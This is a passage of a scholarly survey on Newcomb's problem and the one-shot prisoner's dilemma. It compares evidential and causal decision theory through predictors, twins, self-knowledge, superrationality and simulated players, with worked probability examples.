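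The two repeated games also differ. Woodward notes that the predictor, unlike a prisoner, doesn't rank the outcomes by self-interest, so it isn't clear what would count as rewarding the predictor for cooperating. If ten rounds are announced in advance, a causal player facing a predictor who expects them to repeat their previous move takes one box in the first nine rounds and both boxes in the tenth. Two self-interested prisoners can each foresee that the other will defect in the tenth round whatever happens, so cooperating in the ninth gains them nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. Badici cites Roy Sorensen's opposing view that the same mechanism generates both repeated problems and that much the same solution works for both. But Badici finds repeated Newcomb problems more contrived.

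### What makes the moves match

In a single round, something other than the choice must explain why the forecast matches it. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, treats the puzzle as a common-cause problem, in which some earlier fact causes both the choice and the forecast. A player who expects a good outcome from taking one box is relying on evidence that is still hypothetical while they deliberate. Burgess thinks the player should go by the evidence available at that point.

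Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a rich eccentric offers someone a fortune for intending, tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make them ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention, so the person has a reason to intend to drink but, once they have secured the money, no reason to drink. Burgess sees the same split between intending and acting in Newcomb's problem.

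Before the predictor's examination, the box-chooser can still form an intention that affects the forecast. Two strangers arrested separately have no such opportunity, because neither one's intentions ever reach the other. Whatever makes them alike, such as their upbringing or training, came earlier. So a causal theorist who would advise someone to become a one-boxer before meeting the predictor has no similar advice for a prisoner whose partner has never observed them. This difference doesn't change what either theory recommends at the moment of choice, but lessons about preparing for a predictor may not carry over to the prisoners.

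### A forecast that fits anyone

Neal agrees with Lewis that evidential and causal theorists give conflicting advice in a prisoner's dilemma, but thinks Lewis compared it to the wrong kind of Newcomb problem. If Sue is a tolerable simulation of Alice, she is an equally good simulation of Mary or any other embezzler of the same type. Her decision is therefore a forecast about embezzlers of that type in general.

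Neal therefore constructs an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Let f be the share of some population who would take one box. The predictor puts a million in every player's opaque box if f is above 0.5 and leaves them all empty if f is below 0.5. The players learn that f is either q or 1 − q, where q is between 0.5 and 1, but not which.

A predictor with enough money and a willingness to deceive people could do this in practice. The predictor guesses a value of f, convinces a sample of people that they are facing the problem with the corresponding q, and counts how many take one box. If the share doesn't fit what they were told, the predictor tries another value on a new sample. The early samples are misled, but once the predictor finds a value that fits, what it tells the players is true. The search works if the share of one-boxers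 varies smoothly with the q that people are told and isn't exactly one half when they are told 0.5. It also helps if the players know little about the population, so Neal would prefer Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week to a class of students who all know one another.

This predictor is right about everyone who makes one of the choices and wrong about everyone who makes the other, so no observer would ever record a reliability of 0.8 for both. A player can still believe in one. Suppose q is 0.8, and a player who feels typical of the population thinks that f is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. By Bayes' rule,

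P(f = 0.8 | the player takes one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives a probability of 0.8 that the box is empty if the player takes both. The evidential value is then $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both, the same as with an ordinary predictor that is 80% reliable.

Neal thinks the player should take both boxes, and that this is easier to see here than in the usual story. Either everybody finds a million or nobody does, so the two-boxers in any population leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The question "Why ain't you rich?" therefore no longer works against two-boxers. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because both take their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

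Neal also argues from the player's ignorance of the common causes. If the players are adults in Toronto, the link between them might come from shared genes, the climate or a popular book. Neal thinks it would be clear to someone who knew the exact connections, whatever they were, that taking both boxes was right, so it is also right for someone who doesn't know them. Ahmed, answering a similar argument, says that a player who learns such facts faces a new problem. The player's act is a sign of what is in the box before the player learns them but not afterwards, so a different choice may be rational. Neal's principle is attractive, but an evidential theorist need not accept it.

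### How much strangers of one type reveal about each other

The same reasoning applies to Alice and Sue, except that Alice doesn't know that f, now the share of embezzlers who would cooperate, has one of two values. Her own cooperation makes her think that f is higher, and so raises her probability that Sue will cooperate. (If she already knew f, her choice would tell her nothing more.) Neal measures her earlier knowledge by the number of past cases it is worth, split evenly between cooperation and defection. If it is worth 2*a* cases, then

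q₁ = q₂ = (*a* + 1) / (2*a* + 1)

With twenty cases, *a* is 10 and the reliability is 11/21, or about 0.524. Given the embezzlers' payoffs of a million and a thousand, an evidential Alice cooperates unless she knows the equivalent of about a thousand cases or more.

Smaller stakes change this result. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the reliability has to exceed 5/7. The formula gives a value that high only if *a* is below two-thirds, which means Alice's knowledge is equivalent to less than one and a half cases. Even if she regards every value of f from 0 to 1 as equally likely (*a* = 1), the reliability is only 2/3, so her expected payoff is 2 from cooperating and 2.33 from defecting. Knowing only that both players belong to the same type is rarely enough to make an evidential player cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

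Neal adds that if employers hired pairs of embezzlers at random from one population, cooperators would average $1,000 less than defectors. Cooperators can average more than defectors only if there are several groups and people meet members of their own. With two groups of equal size, one with 80 percent cooperators and the other with 20 percent, cooperators average $680,000 and defectors $321,000, although defectors average $1,000 more within each group. Neal would still defect, because nobody chooses their group by choosing a move. He suspects that people who feel otherwise are really objecting to the players' complete selfishness.

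Lewis could accept most of this, since a forecast about everyone of the player's type is also a forecast about the player. One-boxers lose a favourite argument in the impersonal version, but their calculation doesn't change. The impersonal version also fits some pairs better than others, since a twin or a copy of Alice would be better evidence about Alice than about Mary.

### Four checks and three pairs

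The objections that survive can be turned into four questions about a given game:

1. Is this the only round, with no way for the player's move to influence the other's move or any later payoff?
2. With q₁ and q₂ estimated separately, do they add up to more than 1?
3. Is the link strong enough, given these payoffs, for cooperating to have the higher evidential value?
4. Does the other player's move tell the player something about themselves in particular, or only about people of their type?

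If later rounds depend on this one, the players face a different problem. If the link is missing or too weak, both theories recommend defecting. The answer to the fourth question shows whether the usual Newcomb story or Neal's impersonal one is the better comparison, but it doesn't change what either theory recommends.

The reliabilities below are illustrative. Each cell gives the evidential value of cooperating, then of defecting.

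| Pair | Reliability q | Payoffs of a million and a thousand | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.524 | $524,000 and $477,000 | 1.57 and 2.90 |
| Like-minded colleagues | 0.8 | $800,000 and $201,000 | 2.40 and 1.80 |
| Exact copies | 0.999 | $999,000 and $2,000 | 3.00 and 1.00 |

Strangers who will never meet again pass the first check easily. Their link is impersonal and weak, so the theories conflict only when mutual cooperation is worth far more than the gain from defecting.

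Colleagues are more likely to have a useful link, but they usually have to work together afterwards, so the game isn't a single round. Even in a one-off, anonymous game, a shared background can mislead them. Suppose their firm has trained everyone to defect, and they all know it. A player might then put q₂ at 0.95 but q₁ at only 0.10, because a colleague who cooperated would probably be an exception. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 0.30 and defecting 1.20, so defecting is the better choice under both theories even though the players are like-minded.

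The link between exact copies, such as two runs of one program on the same input, is the strongest and is specific to them. Bermúdez's worry about impossible outcomes is also most serious for exact copies. An evidential player cooperates with a copy at either set of payoffs, and a causal player defects.

Copies also show where replacing the predictor with another prisoner can change the problem. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the player's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, as he assumes, the player can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A simulated player who takes one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real player's box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, Neal calculates the causal advantage of taking one box as

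½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

So in this version causal theorists should take one box too. The argument works because the simulated player wants the real player to have the money. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies, each collects its own payoff and is assumed to care only about that, so a causal player still gains $1,000 by defecting, whichever copy they are. If each copy valued the other's million as its own, cooperating would be better whatever the other did, so the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

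## Choosing between an observer's statistics and the player's own probabilities

The discussion so far has assumed that the player has values for the reliabilities q₁ and q₂. These could come from someone else's records. An observer who has watched a thousand people choose between Newcomb's boxes might report that the forecast was right for 90 percent of those who took one box and 90 percent of those who took both. But the player needs a probability for just their own case, and knows a good deal about it that the observer doesn't.

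### When the observer's figure applies

Neal separates two conditions:

- Accuracy as seen from outside: the forecast is right with probability q among people who take one box, and with the same probability among people who take both.
- Accuracy given what the player knows: the player's own probability that the forecast is right is q whichever option they take, and nothing else they know changes it.

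If B stands for everything the player knows, the second condition is

P(forecast right | one box, B) = P(forecast right | both boxes, B) = q

B includes private facts, such as that the player hated a course in decision theory, has a headache or is leaning towards one box. The evidential calculation requires the player's own probabilities, so a player may use the observer's figure only if the second condition holds too.

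The first condition can hold without the second. Suppose every player lets a spinning wheel decide. Half of them use a wheel that selects one box with probability 0.8, and the other half use a wheel that selects it with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell which wheel a player will use but not where it will stop. If it forecasts one box for the first group and both boxes for the second, it correctly predicts 80 percent of the players who take one box and 80 percent of those who take both. But a player who has picked the first wheel can work out that the million is in the box, wherever the wheel stops.

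Neal finds the same fault in a 2019 game-show story by Viger, Hoefer and Viger, who favour taking one box. The show's oracle, Cassandra, interviews the contestants and correctly predicts their choices 99 percent of the time. The first contestant, a single parent of three, observes that most people who take one box win the million, so the parent takes one box and wins it. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, which is all Cassandra asked her about. Her classmates in the audience scoff at the parent's choice. She takes both boxes and wins $1,000.

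Neal thinks the student chose correctly, though the story seems to make fun of her. Cassandra evidently knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. The student knows this too, so she can infer before choosing that the second box is empty. If she puts the chance that it holds $1 million at 1 percent whatever she does, taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Evidential and causal theorists would therefore both advise her to take both boxes, even though Cassandra's record is genuine.

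Neal then changes the story so that the student has just left a career in military intelligence and has no idea what philosophers think about the boxes. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of what the others do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But she may think her background makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students without being good at predicting former intelligence officers.

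A player can more easily claim to be an exception when the predictor is right 90 percent of the time than when it is right 99.99 percent of the time.

One of Neal's numerical examples shows how much the player's knowledge matters. A predictor divides people into two groups. The larger contains 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members take one box. In the smaller group, 55 percent do. The predictor forecasts one box for everybody in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 13.9 percent of the larger. These forecasts are right for 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers, so an observer will record q = 0.77. What a player should believe depends on what else they know:

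| What the player knows | Probability of the million after taking one box | Probability of the million after taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Only the predictor's record | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| The method, and that they are in the larger group | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| The method, and that they are in the smaller group | 1 | 1 |

An evidential player takes one box in the first case and both boxes in the other two. People will almost certainly know their group if it depends on age or height, but probably not if it depends on brain volume or a gene.

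Many players would be in between, knowing their group but not how its members tend to choose. Neal calculates what these players should believe if the predictor's recorded accuracy is 0.7 and they initially considered every share of one-boxers in each group equally probable. If the groups are the same size, a player's own probability that the prediction is correct is also 0.7. If the groups contain 80 and 20 percent of the population, it is about 0.72 for someone in the larger group and 0.63 for someone in the smaller.

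Definite expectations about how each group behaves can move the figures much further. In Neal's most extreme case, a player in the smaller group should put the forecast's reliability at 0.769 after taking one box and only 0.287 after taking both. Taking one box still has the higher evidential value, but by $55,000 rather than the $399,000 it would be if the player adopted the observer's 0.7.

### The tickle defence

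In the last two rows of the table, knowing the group screens off the choice from the forecast, so the choice gives no further evidence about the forecast. Some evidential theorists think that self-knowledge always has this effect for a rational player. If they are right, they can take both boxes without becoming causal theorists.

In the usual example, Susan would enjoy smoking, and she believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Nearly everyone thinks she should smoke. But smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to tell her to abstain. Its defenders reply that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. They argue that Susan can feel this desire, which they call a "tickle", and that once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion.

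Ellery Eells extended this defence to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. As Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Eells assumed that a common cause of the forecast and the choice can affect a rational person's choice only through that person's beliefs and desires. If T is the player's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, then

P(million | one box, T) = P(million | both boxes, T)

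and taking both boxes has the higher evidential value. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, applied a similar idea to the prisoner's dilemma. He thought that a prisoner who has reached a settled preference between cooperating and defecting already knows nearly as much about the other's choice as they will know after acting.

Neal objects that Eells has to assume that everyone involved is perfectly rational. A common cause could also affect which decision rule people follow. The long argument over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can hold on to a mistaken rule for decades, whichever rule is mistaken. If all players were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice, so predicting it would take no skill.

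For the prisoner's dilemma, Arif Ahmed has a more direct reply. Suppose Alice and her partner deliberate in the same way, and the outcome is partly a matter of chance. Alice may know what she believed and wanted at the start, and which way she was leaning halfway through, without knowing what she will decide. She can find that out only by deciding. Until then, she has to treat either decision as a sign of what her partner will do, because the same kind of reasoning produces both players' decisions.

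Neal finds it odd that Ahmed says this about prisoners, since Ahmed calls it absurd to suppose that Susan's lesion works through her decision rule. Ahmed's reason is that the lesion would also have to make people smoke if they had never heard of the link with cancer, and for them the two decision rules lead to the same choice. That reason doesn't apply to two prisoners who both understand their situation. Lewis's argument also requires people who reason alike, so the tickle defence is weakest in the cases that matter most here.

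### Deliberation as a process

Ahmed's reply concerns the moment of decision. Brian Skyrms had examined the deliberation leading up to it, and his conclusion was also a problem for Eells and Jeffrey.

With the usual amounts, taking one box has the higher evidential value as long as the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given both by more than 0.001. Skyrms supposed that players become more confident that they will take whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. Following Eells and Jeffrey, he also supposed that the gap between the two probabilities of the million closes as players approach certainty about what they will do.

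A player who starts out undecided, with a wide gap, will then drift towards taking one box. The gap shrinks as the player grows more certain. When it reaches 0.001, the two options are equally good and the drift stops, leaving the player almost but not completely sure of taking one box. Only a player who starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes becomes fully certain of doing so. So even if self-knowledge works as Eells thought, evidential players don't reliably end up agreeing with causal ones.

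Huttegger thinks that Skyrms's player stops deliberating too early. When the two options are equally good, the choice still gives some evidence about what is in the box, so the player can learn more by continuing to reflect. In Huttegger's models, the gap keeps closing for as long as the player deliberates, however undecided they are. They may lean towards one box at first, but they start to favour taking both once the gap falls below 0.001, and they end up certain of doing so.

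These models assume that reflection closes the gap, so they don't answer Ahmed, whose prisoners can't tell in advance where their reasoning will lead. Huttegger accepts that the gap may stay open if the predictor knows more than the player about how the player decides. Such a player doesn't act with what Huttegger calls integrity, because something besides their beliefs, their desires and the rule they endorse influences the choice.

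Lewis conceded that a fully rational player with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the two theories at their best. That is a fair aim for a theorist, but a real prisoner is more likely to be only partly rational.

The self-knowledge needed to change an evidential player's mind depends on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding gap is q₁ + q₂ − 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and equal reliabilities, the threshold of 5/7 is a gap of 3/7, about 0.43. A player who starts with q = 0.8 has a gap of 0.6, and defecting becomes the better choice if reflection closes 30 percent of it. With payoffs of a million and a thousand, reflection would have to close more than 99.8 percent of the same gap.

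### Records of how other people chose

A player can also learn too much about other people for their own choice to be informative. Take Neal's embezzlers again, and suppose Alice regards every value of *f*, the share of people like her and Sue who cooperate, as equally probable. Before she chooses, her probability that Sue will cooperate is 1/2. If Alice cooperates, it rises to

∫ *f*² d*f* / ∫ *f* d*f* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

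where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If she defects, it falls to 1/3. So q is 2/3 for each move.

Now an observer shows her the records of *n* earlier players from the same population, half of whom cooperated. Following Neal's method, the reliability becomes

q = (*n*/2 + 2) / (*n* + 3)

With Lewis's payoffs of a million and a thousand, the evidential values are:

| Earlier players on record | Reliability q | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
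|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6667 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| 100 | 0.5049 | $504,854 | $496,146 |
| 1,000 | 0.5004985 | $500,498.50 | $500,501.50 |

If Alice follows evidential decision theory, she still cooperates after 100 records. After 1,000, q is just below Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 and the expected payoff from defecting is $3 higher, so the two theories no longer conflict.

If *c* of the *n* earlier players cooperated, Alice's probability that Sue cooperates is (*c* + 2)/(*n* + 3) if Alice cooperates and (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 3) if she defects. The difference is 1/(*n* + 3), however the earlier players split. Alice's own move counts as one more case, so it matters less as the records grow.

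An observer could easily give Alice the wrong statistic, because moves can match without being linked, as in Sobel's example. Suppose 90 of 100 earlier players cooperated. If the observer pairs people from such a population at random, partners will make the same move about 82 percent of the time. But Alice's own probability that her partner will make the same move as her is 0.893 if she cooperates and 0.117 if she defects, an average of only 0.505.

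So the effect of the records depends on what they are about. A thousand forecasts that proved right 90 percent of the time for each choice would make a player more confident that q is 0.9, which strengthens the evidential case for taking one box. A thousand records of what people chose would weaken the evidential case for cooperating with a stranger from the same population. They would weaken it much less if the partner were Alice's twin, because Alice's own choice would still give her evidence about her twin that records of strangers could not.

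### Whether the puzzle mixes two games

All this assumes that the two theories disagree about one situation. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, deny it. They start from the fact that the joint probability of a choice and a forecast can be written in two ways:

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice, forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

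They take each line to describe a different game. A one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, has in mind a game where the predictor fixes how well the forecast tracks the choice, and the player fixes only the probability of each choice. A two-boxer, whom they call Realist, has in mind a game where the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast, and the player fixes the probability of each choice, which has to be the same whatever the forecast was.

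Wolpert and Benford prove that the predictor and the player can't have all these powers at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time about each choice, and the player is equally likely to take one box or both:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The player takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The player takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The player takes one box with probability 0.9 if the forecast is one box, and with probability 0.1 if the forecast is two. The choice therefore depends on the forecast, but Realist requires the two to be independent. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half unless the player is certain to take a particular option. Wolpert and Benford conclude that there is a single correct answer once the game is specified, and they consider the predictor's exact accuracy a distraction.

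Neal's main answer is that a forecast independent of the choice would involve no skill, which shows that Realist's game isn't Newcomb's problem. He also cites Lewis to show that two-boxers don't need Realist's game. Causal theorists use the overall probability of each forecast, found by adding up a column of the table, and they can do this without assuming that forecast and choice are independent. Each column here adds up to 0.5, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Evidential theorists use the probability of each forecast given the choice, found by dividing an entry by its row total (0.45/0.50 = 0.9), and get $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. The theorists disagree about which of the table's probabilities should guide the choice.

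One-boxers don't need Fearful's game either. Wolpert and Benford say in a footnote that the choice in that game causally influences the forecast. Evidential theorists can deny any such influence and still take one box, because they need only the correlation between choice and forecast.

### Whether players can predict their own choices

The table for the two games includes a probability of one half that the player will take one box. An observer can assign such a probability. Several philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi (whose slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction), deny that players can assign one to their own choice while they are still making it.

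Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show why this is true if we measure belief as Frank Ramsey did, by the bets a person will accept. If someone offers Alice a ticket that pays $10 if Sue cooperates, the most she will pay for it shows how probable she thinks that is. If the ticket pays $10 when Alice herself cooperates, it adds $10 to her reward for cooperating, so her response shows what she wants, not how likely she thinks she is to cooperate. This difficulty applies only to the choice she is making now. She can still bet in the ordinary way on what she will do next year.

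An outside observer can easily supply the missing probability. Liu and Price imagine a digital assistant, Siri, that estimates the probabilities of its owner's actions from past purchases and restaurant bookings. A theorist could use the owner's own probabilities where they exist and Siri's otherwise.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks that players can have probabilities for their own choices. People who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and probability is the standard way to represent uncertainty. They know about their past choices, as an onlooker might, and they can also feel which way they are leaning, so it would be strange if only the onlooker could have a probability. He also imagines a man who is sure that his twin will choose as he does. If the man can't have a probability for his own choice, he can't have one for his twin's either, even though he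 isn't deliberating about what his twin will do.

Levi argues that rational players who assigned probabilities to their options would have to be certain of choosing rationally. They would then regard only the best options as possible, so a theory of choice would have nothing left to rule out. Hájek answers that rational people can doubt their own rationality. Even someone sure of choosing rationally may need to work out which option is rational, and until then the others remain possible.

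According to Liu and Price, much of this dispute is about words. James Joyce, a causal theorist, says that players have self-fulfilling beliefs about their current choice. Ramsey would have called the same states intentions rather than beliefs. Both views let a deliberating player set aside evidence about what they are likely to do. If records show that Alice cooperated in 70 percent of her past games, she doesn't have to be 70 percent sure that she will cooperate in this one.

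The evidential calculation needs only q₁ and q₂, the probabilities about the other player given each of the player's own moves. Ramsey thought that a person could have a probability for one thing given another without having any probability for the second, so the player can still have q₁ and q₂ even if Levi is right. The causal formula requires an overall probability that the other player will cooperate, and with a twin that would depend on the player's probability for their own move. But a causal player can choose without this overall probability, because defecting dominates. Skyrms's and Huttegger's models do need the player's probabilities for their own choices, because they track how those probabilities change during deliberation.

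## Using the correlation to secure cooperation

Suppose a player has settled on values for q₁ and q₂ and thinks the other player will very probably make the same move. Both players care only about themselves, and both would rather get 3 each than 1 each. It seems they could cooperate out of self-interest, simply because they think alike.

Players in a single round have few ways to secure cooperation other than the correlation. The philosopher Pettit points out in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* that players who keep meeting can adopt conditional strategies, such as cooperating for as long as the other does. In a single round they choose independently, so each can only cooperate or defect outright. Talking beforehand doesn't help much either. Both could promise to cooperate, but each would still do better by breaking the promise. If they dislike breaking promises enough to keep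 them, their payoffs have changed and they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The symmetry argument

Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that two rational players could cooperate because each knows that the other will reason in the same way. Lawrence Davis developed the idea in 1977. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he tried to show that cooperating is the rational course in a one-round game under certain conditions. Hofstadter made similar reasoning popular in 1983 under the name "superrationality". In general form, the argument goes like this:

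1. The players have the same options, payoffs and relevant information.
2. In their situation, exactly one move is rational.
3. Both players are rational, so both will make that move.
4. Both of them know all this.
5. So each knows that they will either both cooperate or both defect.
6. Each does better if both cooperate than if both defect.
7. So the rational move is to cooperate.

Premise 2 is stronger than it looks because it rules out rationality allowing either move. Otherwise, two equally rational players with the same information could still choose differently, just as two people with the same tastes can order different dishes. Premise 3 rules out mistakes, so if both premises are true, the players must make the same choice.

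Hofstadter's superrational players assume that everyone like them will settle on the same method of choosing, which may involve chance. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each expects

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

This expected payoff keeps rising until *p* reaches 1, so they cooperate for certain. But if T were 8 instead of 5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*², which is highest when *p* is 0.75. Superrational players would then defect a quarter of the time and expect 3.25 each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

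The weak point is the step from 6 to 7. A causal theorist can accept everything up to 6 and still conclude that both players will defect. Defecting dominates, so it is the only rational move, and the players' moves match because both defect. Neither player can infer which move they will both make just from knowing that their moves will match.

### The causal objection

To get to 7, a player has to treat the two matching outcomes as options to choose between. Take Neal's embezzlers again, and compare two sentences:

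- If Alice cooperates, Sue cooperates.
- If Alice were to cooperate, Sue would cooperate.

A causal theorist can accept the first claim, which is about what to infer from learning that Alice has cooperated, but rejects the second, which is about what difference her cooperating would make. Suppose both women defect. Sue makes up her own mind somewhere else, so if Alice had cooperated, Sue would still have defected, and Alice would have got 0 instead of 1.

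The argument also faces a problem if it succeeds. Once Alice is convinced that both of them will cooperate, the causal calculation gives her 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Sue can do the same calculation, and if both act on it they get 1 each. An evidential theorist replies that this second thought is also part of Alice's reasoning. If she defects because of it, that is evidence that Sue has had the same thought and defected too. So Alice can stick to cooperating if she reasons evidentially, unless she learns something while deliberating that screens off her choice from Sue's. If she reasons causally, she can't stick to cooperating, however sure she is that Sue thinks as she does.

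### Whether strangers can use the link

The title of Pettit's *The prisoner's dilemma is an unexploitable Newcomb problem* (1988) suggests a position between those of Lewis and Davis, that the two problems are the same but the players can't take advantage of this. The title doesn't give the argument. Pettit's remark in the other article that players in a single round choose independently isn't a sufficient argument, because two choices can be causally independent and still be correlated. A correlation can be useless to the players in different ways, depending on who they are.

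Between strangers, the link is usually too weak to reach the threshold of 5/7 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But a player might think that a few strangers reason exactly as she does and that the rest have nothing to do with her. Let *w* be her probability that the other player is an exact match, and let *c* be the probability that a player who isn't a match cooperates. Against a match, cooperating gets her 3 and defecting gets her 1. Against anyone else she loses 2 by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 if the other defects. So

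V(cooperate) − V(defect) = 2*w* − (1 − *w*)(1 + *c*)

If everyone who isn't a match defects, cooperating has the higher evidential value when *w* is above one third. If the non-matches all cooperate, *w* has to be above one half. The case for cooperating is therefore weaker when strangers are more likely to cooperate, because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. Few people would think that a third of strangers reason exactly as they do.

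With payoffs of a million and a thousand, a *w* above 0.001 is enough, whatever the others do. Neal notes that it may be more realistic to assume Alice has some concern for Sue, as long as she cares more about her own extra $1,000. This concern lowers the threshold further. If Sue's getting the million were worth $600 to Alice, she would still be $400 better off defecting, so a causal theorist would still advise her to defect. An evidential Alice would need her choice to shift the probability of Sue's cooperating by only 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.1.

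All of this depends on how different people are, and exact copies don't differ at all.

### Mirror images and software twins

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a huge mirror. He puts his hand against it and feels flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure opposite is his perfect double. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, so does his double. Leslie admits that he doesn't throw the second stone or cause it to fly. But by throwing his own he can make certain that his double throws one, and he calls this "quasi-causing" the second throw. He thinks quasi-causing is as good as causing for getting birds killed. The double also quasi-causes Leslie's throw.

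He then plays a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica of himself, shown on a screen that behaves like a mirror. He gains a thousand minutes of freedom if both confess and a million if neither does. He first tests the replica by biting his tongue, waving his arms, and lunging for the "confess" button while pretending to blow his nose. The replica does the same every time. Leslie thinks nobody who had watched this for hours would press "confess" on the grounds that it gains him more freedom whatever the replica does.

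Leslie's best argument replaces the replica with an actor who watches the player and tries to press the same button. The actor sometimes fails, so all four outcomes are possible. Confessing would be foolish because the actor will probably copy it, even though confessing looks better in both columns of a table of the outcomes. Leslie concludes that such a table doesn't show that the player should confess when facing the replica either.

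A causal theorist can agree about the actor, because the player's choice influences what the actor does. The columns therefore aren't causally independent of the choice, and the dominance principle doesn't apply. The player's choice has no such influence on the replica. Leslie still has to show that quasi-causing should count, and this depends on what we hold fixed when we ask what would have happened if he hadn't thrown his stone. Causal theorists keep the past as it was and change only his choice, so the double still throws and the symmetry breaks. Leslie keeps the symmetry, so the double doesn't throw, but then something earlier must have been different in both halves of the universe.

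Leslie wants to avoid telling people to give up a harmless habit because it is a sign of bad genes. He says that people can quasi-cause behaviour that comes from a nature they share with someone else, but not the shared nature itself. Someone's smoking can therefore quasi-cause an identical twin to smoke, but not to have a gene for a disease. Most people want these answers, but it is hard to see what justifies them. In a deterministic universe, the twin could have acted differently only if something earlier had been different. So if we suppose that one twin acted differently and infer that the other would have too, we should also infer that some causes of the other's behaviour would have been different.

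Joe Carlsmith describes a version without the mirror, in which two copies of a deterministic program play the dilemma after receiving exactly the same inputs. If one copy draws something on a whiteboard, the other draws it too, even if it is light-years away. Carlsmith counts this as a kind of control and finds it very strange. *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a set of comments on his essay, attributes the apparent "magic" to a faulty framing.

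The two programs can make different moves only if something goes wrong, such as a hardware fault. A causal player still defects, for a gain it would get only if its own move changed while the other copy's stayed the same. Causal advice is hardest to accept in this case. An evidential copy has the strongest reason to cooperate that evidence could give it. Copies can therefore use the correlation to secure cooperation if they treat it as a reason to cooperate; otherwise they will get 1 each.

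### When the forecast is a simulation

A causal theorist who won't treat a correlation as a reason can still take one box when the predictor works by conscious simulation, since the player may then be the simulation. Neal works out what the real player receives in each case:

| | Player is real, simulation took one box | Player is real, simulation took both | Player is simulated, real player takes one box | Player is simulated, real player takes both |
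|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in the first two columns and $1,000,000 worse in the last two, so neither option dominates. The causal advantage of $499,500 for one box assumes even odds of being the simulation, but taking one box is better whenever the player's probability of being simulated, *s*, is above 1/1,001. Above that threshold, *s* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *s*) × $1,000.

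The evidential advantage is $999,000 × q, which is nearly twice the causal figure when the simulation is almost perfect. Neal explains the difference by pointing out that there are two decision-makers. The causal figure is the benefit of one of them taking one box, and if both do, the total is $999,000.

A simulation that didn't care whether the real player got the money would have nothing at stake, so it could decide as if it were real, and causal reasoning would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for someone to be so indifferent when they have nearly the same thoughts as the real player and may, for all they know, be that player. He is less confident that anyone could build the simulation. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, though the state of a program on an ordinary computer is easy to copy.

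The player and the simulations don't have to act as one person, either. If the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority, Neal finds that the best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. When only one of the four players takes both boxes, the prediction doesn't change, and if that player is the real one, they gain $1,000. On average, this plan earns eight cents more than always taking one box.

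### Whether the device works in general

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far causal decision theory (CDT) can get in this way, and in particular whether a causal player with suitable beliefs about who and where they are could always follow the policy that would have looked best in advance, taking correlations into account.

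They describe a predictor as if it ran simulations, even if it doesn't. For example, a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time might toss a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the player and does what the simulation indicates. A player could then be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. If these three positions get equal weight, the probability of being simulated is one third. Some philosophers would instead give heads and tails one half each and split the tails half between the real and simulated player, which makes the probability one quarter. The causal advantage of taking one box is about $332,667 on the first view and $249,250 on the second.

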